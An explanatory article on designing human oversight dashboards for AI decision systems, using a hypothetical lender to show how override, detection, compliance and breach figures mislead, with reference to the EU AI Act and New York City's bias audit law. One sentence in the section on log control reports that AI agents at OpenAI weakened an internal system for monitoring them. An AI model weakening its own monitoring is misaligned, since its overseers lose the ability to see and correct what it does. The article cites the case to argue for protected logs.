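# Human oversight dashboards for AI systems: which metrics on decisions, interventions and bias are useful and how they mislead

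## What an oversight dashboard shows and what it is for

An oversight dashboard is a regularly updated display of figures on how an AI system and the people overseeing it are performing. Organisations build these dashboards where AI makes or recommends decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. The reader is often a manager or compliance officer who sees few individual cases and has to judge from the figures whether the oversight is working.

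Most of the figures fall into five categories. Compliance status shows whether the controls, documents and reviews that a law or policy requires are in place. Breaches are confirmed violations of a law, a policy or a threshold. Flags are marks that a rule, a model or a person puts on decisions that may violate a policy. Interventions are human actions that change what the AI does, such as correcting a decision, passing it to a senior colleague, or pausing or shutting down the whole system. Fairness metrics compare outcomes for different groups, such as a bank's loan approval rates for women and men.

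A hypothetical lender uses an AI that makes 10,000 recommendations a month, each to approve or decline one loan application. A human reviewer checks each recommendation and can override it by making a different decision. In the first month, the dashboard shows 400 overrides. A manager could take this as a sign that the reviewers are alert, that the AI is poor, or that the reviewers are changing good recommendations. To tell which is right, she needs to know what the reviewers are there to achieve, and she needs figures other than the override count.

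### What human oversight is for

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. The goal is to reduce risk, and effectiveness is judged by whether harms become less likely and less severe. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly considers oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By this standard, a reviewer who opens every file but improves no outcomes has not provided effective oversight.

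*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions for effective oversight from the case of someone who reliably averts a risk. There must be an action that would avert the risk (causal power), and the person must be able to carry it out (self-control), know that the risk is there and which action helps (epistemic access), and want to avert it (fitting intentions).

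Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much they need depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a tool that ranks university applicants may only need someone who can disregard its output and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an office that ignores the reviewer's changes by default. The EDPS describes a similar case in Poland, where between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

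Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

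The last condition, fitting intentions, is easy to overlook because it concerns what people are trying to do. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against welfare claims and sent out debt notices automatically. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, and in theory they had the power and understanding to stop a bad one. But the EDPS recounts that internal targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

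A dashboard contributes mostly to epistemic access, by giving people information. Even a very good dashboard can't give a reviewer the authority to say no, more time per case, or a manager who welcomes disagreement.

A useful dashboard has to detect both when reviewers rely on the system too much and when they rely on it too little. Even a well-placed reviewer can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs.

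### Who reads it

Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often needs at least three layers, each with its own staff, interventions and pace, so a single overseer at one screen is often not enough.

On the real-time layer, people watch single outputs and can halt, change or override them before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. On the systemic layer, people deal with patterns across many cases and make slower, larger changes by recalibrating, retraining or redesigning the system, or by changing how people work with it. On the compliance layer, staff enforce legal and contractual obligations, and can require a fix or have the system stopped.

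In their hiring example, people in different roles need different information. An AI scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 percent fit. Poor audio makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore gets a warning tool that tracks audio quality and transcription errors for the applicant she is assessing. A technician gets a benchmark dashboard that highlights out-of-bounds values and includes several fairness metrics. Compliance officers decide whether the problems reported by the other two are fairness issues.

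These groups also differ in how often they monitor the system. In the radiology example, doctors monitor continuously while they read scans. Senior clinicians and safety teams review alert rates, patterns of false positives, clusters of overrides and similar data weekly or monthly, and again after an incident or a software update. Compliance staff work from scheduled audits and reports of serious incidents. For air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues add compliance dashboards that show the status of each control and measures of how complete the evidence is.

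At the lender, a reviewer deciding on one application needs the applicant's file, the recommendation and a warning if, say, the income data are missing. Last month's override rate is almost useless to her at that moment. The team that maintains the model needs such rates, tracked over time and split by group and model version, because drift and unequal treatment rarely show in a single file. The compliance officer needs the confirmed breaches, what anyone did about them, and the documents behind each "compliant" mark. A single screen for all three would probably serve only one of them well.

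Splitting the work also creates risks. Summing up many cases can hide the errors that matter most, which Gaube and colleagues list as one way systemic dashboards fail in radiology. When they filled in their template for the hiring case, they also found that if two people both formally held the oversight role, neither might take responsibility. A dashboard that both can see doesn't fix this, because each may assume the other is watching it.

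### What the EU AI Act requires

Oversight of this kind is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places most of its obligations on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. The invented lender would therefore be covered if it operated in the EU. Four of the Act's articles matter for a dashboard.

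The central one is *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text. It requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

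The European Commission's *Article 12* covers the logs that a dashboard draws on. It requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to the fuller text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's guide, the logs must help with spotting risks, monitoring after release and monitoring the system in operation. Whether ordinary logs are enough is disputed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that records of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures concern who delegated what to whom and whether anyone actually exercised oversight.

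The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a system, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules of EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty, so banking supervision may shape a bank's dashboard more than the AI Act does. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

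The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main high-risk duties, including those in Articles 12, 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 regardless. The postponement applies only to Chapter III of the Act, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. Article 72 is in a later chapter and so is not postponed, but it requires providers to evaluate compliance with requirements in Chapter III.

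Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no metric for it, such as a minimum override rate or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, identifies when oversight is sufficiently effective as an open legal question. An organisation building a dashboard therefore has to choose its own measures and be ready to defend them.

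### The lender's first month

Suppose that someone could look behind the lender's 400 overrides and find out which of the 10,000 recommendations were wrong. The answer is 500. Every case then falls into one of four cells:

| | Reviewer accepted | Reviewer overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Recommendation right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

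Four rates can be calculated from this table. They are easy to confuse because the numerator of each is a number of overrides, but they differ in which overrides are included and in the denominator.

- The override rate is overrides divided by all recommendations reviewed: 400 / 10,000, or 4%.
- The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override: 200 / 500, or 40%.
- The false override rate is the share of right recommendations that reviewers override: 200 / 9,500, or about 2.1%.
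- Override precision is the share of overrides that replaced a wrong recommendation: 200 / 400, or 50%.

Because there are only two possible decisions, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, and overriding a right one creates an error. So the reviewers removed 200 errors and introduced 200 new ones. The lender ends the month with 500 errors, 300 that the reviewers missed and 200 that they introduced. It would have had the same number if it had employed no reviewers and followed the AI every time.

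This may seem odd, since the reviewers are clearly not guessing. They are 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one (40% against 2.1%). The trouble is that there are also 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, and the two ratios cancel. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, the problem of picking out a signal against a noisy background, and in that language the detection rate is the hit rate and the false override rate is the false alarm rate. When the signal is rare, even a low false alarm rate produces a lot of false alarms. Review reduces the number of errors only if

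detection rate / false override rate > right recommendations / wrong recommendations,

which, for a two-way decision, is the same as saying that override precision must be above 50%.

If the AI improves, the same reviewers can therefore introduce more errors than they catch. Suppose the supplier improves the model so that only 200 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong, while the reviewers' detection rate and false override rate stay the same. They now catch 80 errors and introduce about 206. The lender ends up with about 326 wrong decisions, compared with 200 if it had used the AI alone. This is only an illustration, because the reviewers' habits might change as the AI improved.

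Equal numbers of errors can also cause unequal harm. The reviewers corrected the decisions of 200 applicants and introduced errors for 200 different ones. If they mostly stopped ruinous loans and mostly introduced refusals that applicants could quickly appeal, the month was a success even though the total number of errors stayed the same. The definition in Gaube and colleagues includes both the severity and the likelihood of harm, and an error count covers only part of that.

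### Activity and effectiveness

If 350 of the 400 overrides had replaced wrong recommendations and 50 had replaced right ones, the lender would have finished with 200 errors (150 missed, 50 introduced). If the split had been reversed, it would have finished with 800. The override rate is 4% in all three versions of the month because it measures activity, or how often reviewers overrode a recommendation. Effectiveness, as the definitions of oversight use the term, depends on whether those overrides reduced harm.

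Many common dashboard figures measure activity, such as the number of cases reviewed, flags raised and staff trained, or whether a compliance checklist is complete. The detection rate and the false override rate come closer to measuring effectiveness, because they compare what reviewers did with what they should have done. The number and severity of wrong decisions left after review come closer still. Langer and colleagues propose measures of both kinds for evaluating oversight. Following the oversight protocol is activity, while catching and overriding erroneous outputs, and long-term performance, relate to effectiveness.

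Activity figures are still worth having. A count of opened files will show if a reviewer never opens them and so can't be catching errors in them. But Robodebt's volume targets were also activity figures, and staff could meet them by sending out notices that nobody had properly checked.

The difference in effort probably explains much of the imbalance. The lender can calculate its override rate from the log, which records 400 overrides and 9,600 acceptances. To calculate the other three rates, it has to find out which recommendations were wrong. That requires separate tests, such as having someone decide a sample of cases again without seeing the first answer.

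## Choosing the questions and recording the data

An organisation does better to start from a harm and then work out what data it needs, because it finds out early what data it lacks. If it starts from the data it already has, it will mostly end up with activity figures such as the override rate.

### From a harm to a figure

For wrongful refusal at the lender, the steps are:

1. Name the harm. The lender refuses an applicant who meets its own lending criteria.
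2. Write down the question that a named person must answer about it. The head of lending has to know what share of last month's refusals were wrong, and whether the errors came from the AI or the reviewers.
3. Write down the decision that depends on the answer. If more than 5% of refusals were wrong, she will reopen all of that month's refusals. She will also have the supplier fix the model, or retrain the reviewers, depending on where the errors arose.
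4. Choose a figure. The lender picks the number of refusals it reversed on appeal, which costs little to count.
5. Choose the denominator. The question is about refusals, so the lender divides by all refusals, including those that nobody appealed.
6. Choose a check that would expose a misleading value. The lender uses blind re-review: someone decides a random sample of the refused applications again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

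Suppose the lender refused 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants in the first month. Sixty of them appealed and 30 won, so the dashboard shows that 1% of refusals were wrong, and the head of lending does nothing. The blind re-review covers 300 refusals, and the second reviewer would have approved 30 of them, or 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points. Second reviewers make mistakes too, but probably not enough to explain a tenfold gap. More likely, most people who were wrongly refused never appealed.

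The denominator matters as much as the count. The same 30 successful appeals are 50% of appeals, 1% of refusals and 0.3% of applications. An applicant would want to know how likely she is to be refused if she qualifies. If the lender wrongly refused 300 applicants and wrongly approved 200, then 7,100 applicants qualified (6,800 approved and 300 refused), and a qualified applicant's chance of refusal was 300 in 7,100, or about 4.2%.

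Writing down in advance the decision each figure will inform helps keep the dashboard short. If the head of lending would do the same thing whether a figure was 1% or 10%, she doesn't need it.

The lender also has to decide what "wrong" means. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a standard record of how experts respond to AI advice, with separate scores for whether the advice follows policy and whether evidence supports it. In its hypothetical mortgage case, the AI recommends rejecting an applicant because of a short employment history. This follows the lender's policy, but research has found that short employment history only weakly predicts default after accounting for income stability. A lender that defines "wrong" as "against policy" would count this refusal as correct. It could instead ask whether the applicant would have repaid, but it never finds that out for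 people it refuses, which is known as the selective labels problem.

An organisation can also take its questions from the law. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into guiding questions for providers of recruitment AI. They leave empirical evaluation to future work. These questions help a provider collect evidence of compliance, but someone still has to connect each one to a harm and a decision.

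### The decision record

Nine fields cover most of what the lender needs to know about each decision.

| Field | What to record | What the lender can't calculate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application number, and the file as it stood at the time | The number of separate applications, the denominator of many rates |
| Model version | Version of the model and of the lending policy | Override rates before and after an update |
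| Recommendation and score | Approve or decline, and the model's risk score | The override rate, overall and in borderline cases |
| What the reviewer saw | Score, warnings and explanations on the screen | The override rate with and without a given warning |
| Time opened and closed | Both timestamps | Review time |
| Decision | Approve or decline, after review | The refusal rate |
| Reason | Why the reviewer accepted or overrode | The share of overrides due to, say, wrong income data |
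| Later outcome | Repayment, arrears or default | The default rate on loans that reviewers approved against the AI's advice |
| Appeal | Whether the applicant appealed, and the result | The share of refusals reversed on appeal |

Comparing the AI's recommendation with the reviewer's decision answers the second half of the head of lending's question. In 180 of the 300 wrongful refusals, the AI might have wrongly recommended declining and the reviewer accepted. In the other 120, the reviewer would then have overridden a correct recommendation to approve. Retraining reviewers to override less would reduce the second kind of error but could increase the first.

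The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a mandatory questionnaire for automated decision systems, covers some of the same information, including audit trails, the reasons a system gives for its decisions, and the process for challenging those decisions. Fairness metrics also need data on protected characteristics, which many organisations don't hold.

Two recent proposals show how software could fill in such a record. Tempest-Walters uses a language model to extract eight fields from the conversation between an expert and an AI: the task, the AI's conclusion, its justification, the severity of a possible error, the two scores, whether the expert overrode the advice, and what the expert chose instead. The last field is a useful addition when there are more than two options. If reviewers keep replacing "decline" with "approve a smaller loan", the lender learns that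 they disagree with the AI and what they prefer.

He has tested only a small part of this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57 treatment plans, three for each of 19 fictional rheumatology patients: one from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 and one from a board of specialists. It scored every plan twice, and gave the same policy score in 84% of cases and the same evidence score in 81%. This shows how consistent the scores are, but not whether they are right. The specialists scored no higher on evidence than GPT-3.5 and lower than GPT-4, partly because the model gave no credit for sound reasoning from outside the official guideline. No expert used a live override button, and the lending case is only an illustration.

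The severity ratings also show that a field can look reliable but be of little use. The two runs agreed in 88% of cases, but the scorer had put 52 of the 57 plans in the highest category, so the runs would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect. A lender whose reviewers mark nine cases in ten as "high risk" can't use that field to decide which to review first.

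*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) uses production traces, which are time-stamped records of each step a program takes while in use. In the paper's example, an AI loan-approval assistant leaves a trace with the model's name, its response time and hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that no longer match if anyone alters the text. The platform then links the trace to a human review, with the reviewer's identity, decision and comments. Naik and colleagues appear to have developed the platform themselves. They give only this example and report no evaluation, so it's unknown whether such records improve the oversight of loans.

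### Choices about what to record

Much of the evidence on recording reasons comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about risky prescriptions. An "override" there means prescribing the drug despite the warning.

Override reasons chosen from a fixed list are easy to count, but the counts may mean little. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. The reason given for 43% of them was "physician approved override", which does not explain the decision, and another 38% had no recorded reason. Doctors typed an explanation in under 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

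More specific reasons can be untrue. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked patients' charts at primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. Prescribers had chosen "will monitor as recommended" for 121 overrides that the researchers judged appropriate, but the monitoring took place in only 43 (35.5%) of these cases. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so others may have been more diligent. A missing explanation also doesn't always mean that the prescriber had no good reason. In 80 cases prescribers had chosen "other" and explained nothing, but the researchers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them.

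Free text is most valuable for problems that nobody anticipated. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that told emergency doctors to give insulin. Doctors kept replying that the patient was already on it, which led researchers to a logical error in the alert. An earlier study it cites used such comments to find malfunctions in 26% of alert rules. The volume of comments used to be an obstacle, since doctors at one US medical centre wrote 85,886 in a year. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts, and five experts rated its summaries as more complete than two physicians' summaries and about as clear and accurate.

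A fixed list can also leave out disagreement. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of one blood-pressure alert, the options included "will review chart" and "will discuss with patient", but nothing for a doctor who thought the advice was wrong. Some doctors said so in the comments. The lender could use a short list of reasons that someone can verify, such as "payslip contradicts the income figure", plus "I disagree with the policy" and an optional comment. It should also ask for reasons for a sample of acceptances, because accepting becomes the quicker choice if only overrides require a reason.

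The lender can also choose whether reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Tempest-Walters warns that experts who see a low score next to the AI's advice may override the advice more often because of the score. He therefore doesn't use overrides to test whether his scores are valid, though he hasn't measured the effect. Having reviewers decide first gives the lender a judgement that the AI hasn't influenced, but it takes more time per case. The lender could do this for a random 500 cases a month and record both the first and the final decision. Suppose reviewers initially disagree with the AI in 50 of these cases and then switch to its answer in 30. An ordinary log would contain only the 20 remaining overrides, or 4% of cases, although the reviewers' own judgement differed from the AI's in 10%. The lender would still have to find out whether the reviewers were right to switch.

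The nine basic fields are easy to record, so the lender should keep them for every case. A 1% sample would contain 100 cases, with about four overrides and three wrongful refusals, too few to compare months or groups. Sampling makes more sense for time-consuming work such as blind re-review. The lender should also check the settings of any tracing software, which may keep only a sample by default.

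How long to keep the record depends on which field takes longest to fill in. The AI Act's six-month minimum is too short for a loan that defaults in its second year. But *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the German engineering association VDE, describes two draft standards under which organisations should store logs long term only for legal or regulatory purposes, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart, EN 18229-1. Neither was final on 5 June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), although ISO has since listed ISO/IEC 24970 as "under publication". A reasonable compromise is to delete bulky traces early and keep the short decision record for as long as the lender can justify. Traccia similarly stores human reviews in a separate database, which the routine deletion of traces doesn't affect.

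The record also lets the lender monitor its reviewers. With a code for each reviewer, the lender can see whether one person makes most of the overrides, but it can also rank staff by speed. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, point out that oversight can be monotonous and stressful, and people need a sense of agency to do it well. In their workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. A speed ranking would probably make such work worse and encourage reviewers to skim. The lender can show results by team, restrict access to individual records, and tell reviewers what it collects and why. Employment and data protection law may set tighter limits.

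### How logs distort the figures

Some interventions never reach the log. In Tempest-Walters's design, an override counts only if the expert uses the override button. At the lender, a reviewer might notice a wrong income figure, correct it and run the model again. If the AI then recommends approval and she accepts, the log shows only an acceptance. If reviewers do this 100 times in a month, the dashboard still shows 400 overrides, although they changed the result in 500 cases. Logging both the original and new recommendations makes these changes visible.

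Timestamps can overstate how long reviews take. If a reviewer spends four minutes on each of nine cases and leaves a tenth case open overnight for 16 hours, her average review time is about 100 minutes, while her median is four. Pausing the clock when the screen is idle helps, but even an accurate time doesn't show how carefully she read the file.

Switching to a new model version can distort a trend. Suppose the override rate is 4% under the old model and 2% under the new one, and the lender switches halfway through the month. The dashboard shows 3% for the month, which is neither model's rate. Tempest-Walters proposes stamping each record with the policy and category versions in force at the time. If someone later splits a category in two, both new categories keep a link to the old one, so the lender can still add them together and compare the total with earlier months. However, the lender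 can't tell from the stamps why the override rate changed. The new model may be better, or the reviewers may trust it more.

### Who controls the log

The system under oversight must not be able to change or switch off its own log. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened an internal system for monitoring them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The lender's model is much simpler than these agents, but a faulty update could still stop its logging. The reviewers and the supplier also have a motive to make the record look better, so neither should be able to edit or delete entries. The draft standards that VDE describes call for rules on who can read, write and delete logs.

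A log that is protected against editing can still be incomplete. Traccia collects its data inside the application it records, and a hash can show that someone altered an entry but not that the application never created one. To find missing entries, the lender needs a count from another source. If its payment and correspondence systems show 10,000 decisions and the log contains 9,940, someone should trace the other 60. They may have been lost at random through technical faults, or they may all be cases that reviewers handled by phone.

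## Reporting compliance status and breaches over time

Once the lender has a log it can trust, it can start reporting on compliance. Compliance status condenses more information than any other figure on the dashboard. One green mark may stand for dozens of documents, tests and judgements, and a manager who sees it can't tell which of them anyone has checked.

### How a status gets its colour

Compliance reporting starts with a control, which is a specific thing the organisation does to prevent or catch a harm. Someone gathers evidence about the control and compares it with a threshold, and a named person signs off the result. One of the lender's controls is yearly training for reviewers on the AI's limits, and the evidence is the training register. The lender has chosen green for at least 95% of reviewers up to date, amber for from 80% to just under 95%, and red for below 80%. This month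 19 of its 20 reviewers (95%) are up to date, so the compliance officer signs off a green.

That green status could mislead in several ways. The register shows who attended the course but not what they learned. If the last course was in March and the supplier replaced the model in May, the reviewers trained on a system they no longer use. The threshold can also make a small change look big. If one more reviewer's training lapses, the share falls to 90% and the status turns amber, although the oversight is barely any worse. And if the manager who runs the training also signs it off, she is assessing her own work. These problems are easier to spot if each colour appears with the date of the evidence, the threshold and the name of the person who signed it off.

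The same colour can also cover different faults. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines the questionnaires that organisations fill in to check their systems against the AI Act. Similar answers can come from a system with no performance measures, one that nobody monitors after release, and one that someone monitors without having decided what counts as acceptable. Each needs a different fix. The paper's software sorts answers by type of fault. It treats words like "partially" or "roadmap" in the evidence note as a sign that a "yes" is premature, which a human checker could also do. On 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, it scored 0.83 on a measure that combines missed gaps and false alarms (1 is perfect), against 0.53 for the best alternative. The test was small, and the software only reads what organisations write about themselves, so it would probably accept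 a confident false answer.

### Checklists and performance tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes ways to check oversight, ranging from checklists to empirical tests. A checklist turns Article 14 of the AI Act into statements that an auditor can tick, for example that the overseer has had adequate training, knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as by testing which way of explaining the AI's output helps overseers most.

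The lender could have ticked all of those statements in its first month, when its reviewers caught only 40% of wrong recommendations.

Checklists are still useful because they are cheap, auditors already know how to use them, and they are good at exposing missing controls. If the override button doesn't work, an auditor can tell that oversight has failed without running an experiment. A manager therefore learns more from a red mark on a checklist than from a green one. A checklist also sets the standard in advance. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can justify it in hindsight as the best possible option. They expect the uncertainty to be hardest on small businesses, which can't afford a compliance department for AI.

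The argument for performance tests is that they measure the outcome the law is meant to achieve and can show which changes would improve it. But they require money and people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one setting may not apply to another, and it's unclear how often to repeat a test when the software or staff change. Some requirements also have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once.

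Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That trigger would be too narrow for the lender, whose checklist showed a clear pass. The lender would do better to test its reviewers on a fixed schedule and after every model update, and to report the checklist and test results separately, perhaps as "control in place" and "control works".

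### Combined scores

A single score for the whole system can hide a serious failure. Suppose the lender scores six controls: documentation, data quality, logging, security, training and human oversight. The first five score 100%. Human oversight scores 40% because reviewers detect only 40% of wrong recommendations. The average is (5 × 100 + 40) / 6, or 90%. If the dashboard shows green for scores of 90% and above, the system is rated green even though reviewers miss three in every five wrong recommendations.

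Adding easy controls makes this worse. With 11 controls at 100% and oversight still at 40%, the average is 95%. Leaving out an untested control also raises the average. If the lender had never measured its detection rate and averaged only the other five controls, it would have scored 100%.

Showing the lowest score next to the average would reveal the problem. The lender could go further and give the whole system the colour of its worst control, but with dozens of controls, a minor one will nearly always be red and managers may stop paying attention. A reasonable compromise is to pick a few controls, including human oversight, that must each pass whatever the average.

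### New York City's bias audit law

Compliance status under New York City's Local Law 144 was easy to misread in both directions. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports impact ratios, calculated as each group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

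That autumn, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The resulting study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

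It would be natural to conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, but the researchers reject that reading. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes them, so two of them could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no visible audit might:

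- not use such a tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
- still be looking or waiting for an auditor;
- have an audit and be keeping it private to limit its legal risk;
- notify candidates by email or post instead of on its website;
- have posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some employers that hadn't visibly complied would be violating the law and some wouldn't, but an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied, but they couldn't calculate a violation rate because they didn't know how many employers the law covered. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

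The published audits can't be assumed to represent the missing ones. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, a common rule of thumb for possible discrimination, but several auditors in a companion study said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This pattern is what one would expect if employers had held back bad results, though *Null Compliance* can't prove that they did.

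The city made the opposite mistake and found too little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential issues. Nobody has confirmed these as violations, and some companies may have had more than one. A plausible reason for the large gap is that city staff had not used their own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

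The 32 companies were also an odd group for judging compliance in general. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so even the most careful review of them could not have found a company that should have published an audit but hadn't.

For those companies, the city relied mainly on complaints, of which it received very few. Few people may have had anything to complain about, or their complaints may not have got through. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm works on bias audits, write that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined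 to research why complaints were so rare.

An oversight dashboard therefore needs a status for "unknown". Suppose the lender has 40 controls, of which 30 pass, two fail and eight have no current evidence. It could report 94% compliance by counting only the 32 controls with evidence, or 75% by counting all 40. Showing the eight in grey, as unknown, is less misleading than either figure. "Not applicable" should be a separate status, recorded with the reason and the name of the person who decided it. The software that Driouich and colleagues built treats a bare "N/A" as a possible gap, but accepts it for fairness risks if the evidence note says that the system uses no demographic data. In lending, even that reason should be checked, because an applicant's postcode can reveal a good deal about ethnicity.

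### Confirmed breaches and their dates

A breach count can mislead because a flag counts as a breach only once someone has confirmed it. Suppose one month produces 60 flags, of which investigators confirm nine, dismiss 30 and leave 21 open. Reporting 60 breaches would overstate the total, and reporting nine could understate it, because some of the open cases may turn out to be breaches. If the investigators fall behind, the breach count will drop even though nothing has improved. The dashboard should show the open cases next to the confirmed ones.

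Each breach also has at least two dates, when it occurred and when someone discovered it. For example, an auditor at the lender might discover in June that a faulty new template left the reasons for refusal out of 12 letters in March. If the dashboard sorts breaches by discovery date, all 12 appear in June, and March looks better than it was. Sorting by occurrence date puts them in March, where someone can connect them to the template. The lender should keep both dates, because the three-month gap shows how slowly it detects this sort of error. It should also record that the 12 breaches had one cause.

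Sorting breaches by when they occurred nearly always makes recent months look too good, because some breaches are found late. The lender may know of four breaches in May when it reports on 1 June, and of seven by September, after late complaints and audits. Comparing August's first figure with May's final one could then suggest an improvement that doesn't exist. The lender can mark recent months as provisional, or compare months by counting only breaches found within, say, 60 days of when they occurred.

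### Chance variation

Suppose the lender checks the same number of cases each month and has averaged six breaches a month over a year. It then records four breaches one month and nine the next. The dashboard shows a red arrow and an increase of 125%.

A control chart helps readers judge whether such a rise needs an explanation. It plots the monthly counts around their average, with limits that mark how far chance alone would normally move them. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the average. If breaches occur independently, the standard deviation of a monthly count is about the square root of the average, so for an average of 6 the limits are 6 ± 3 × √6, or 6 ± 7.3. A count can't be negative, so the range is 0 to about 13. Both four and nine are well inside it.

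If breaches average a steady six a month, chance alone would produce nine or more in about 15% of months. A dashboard that turned red above eight would do so nearly twice a year even though nothing had changed. Each time, someone would have to explain the red status, and might retrain staff or rewrite a procedure for no reason.

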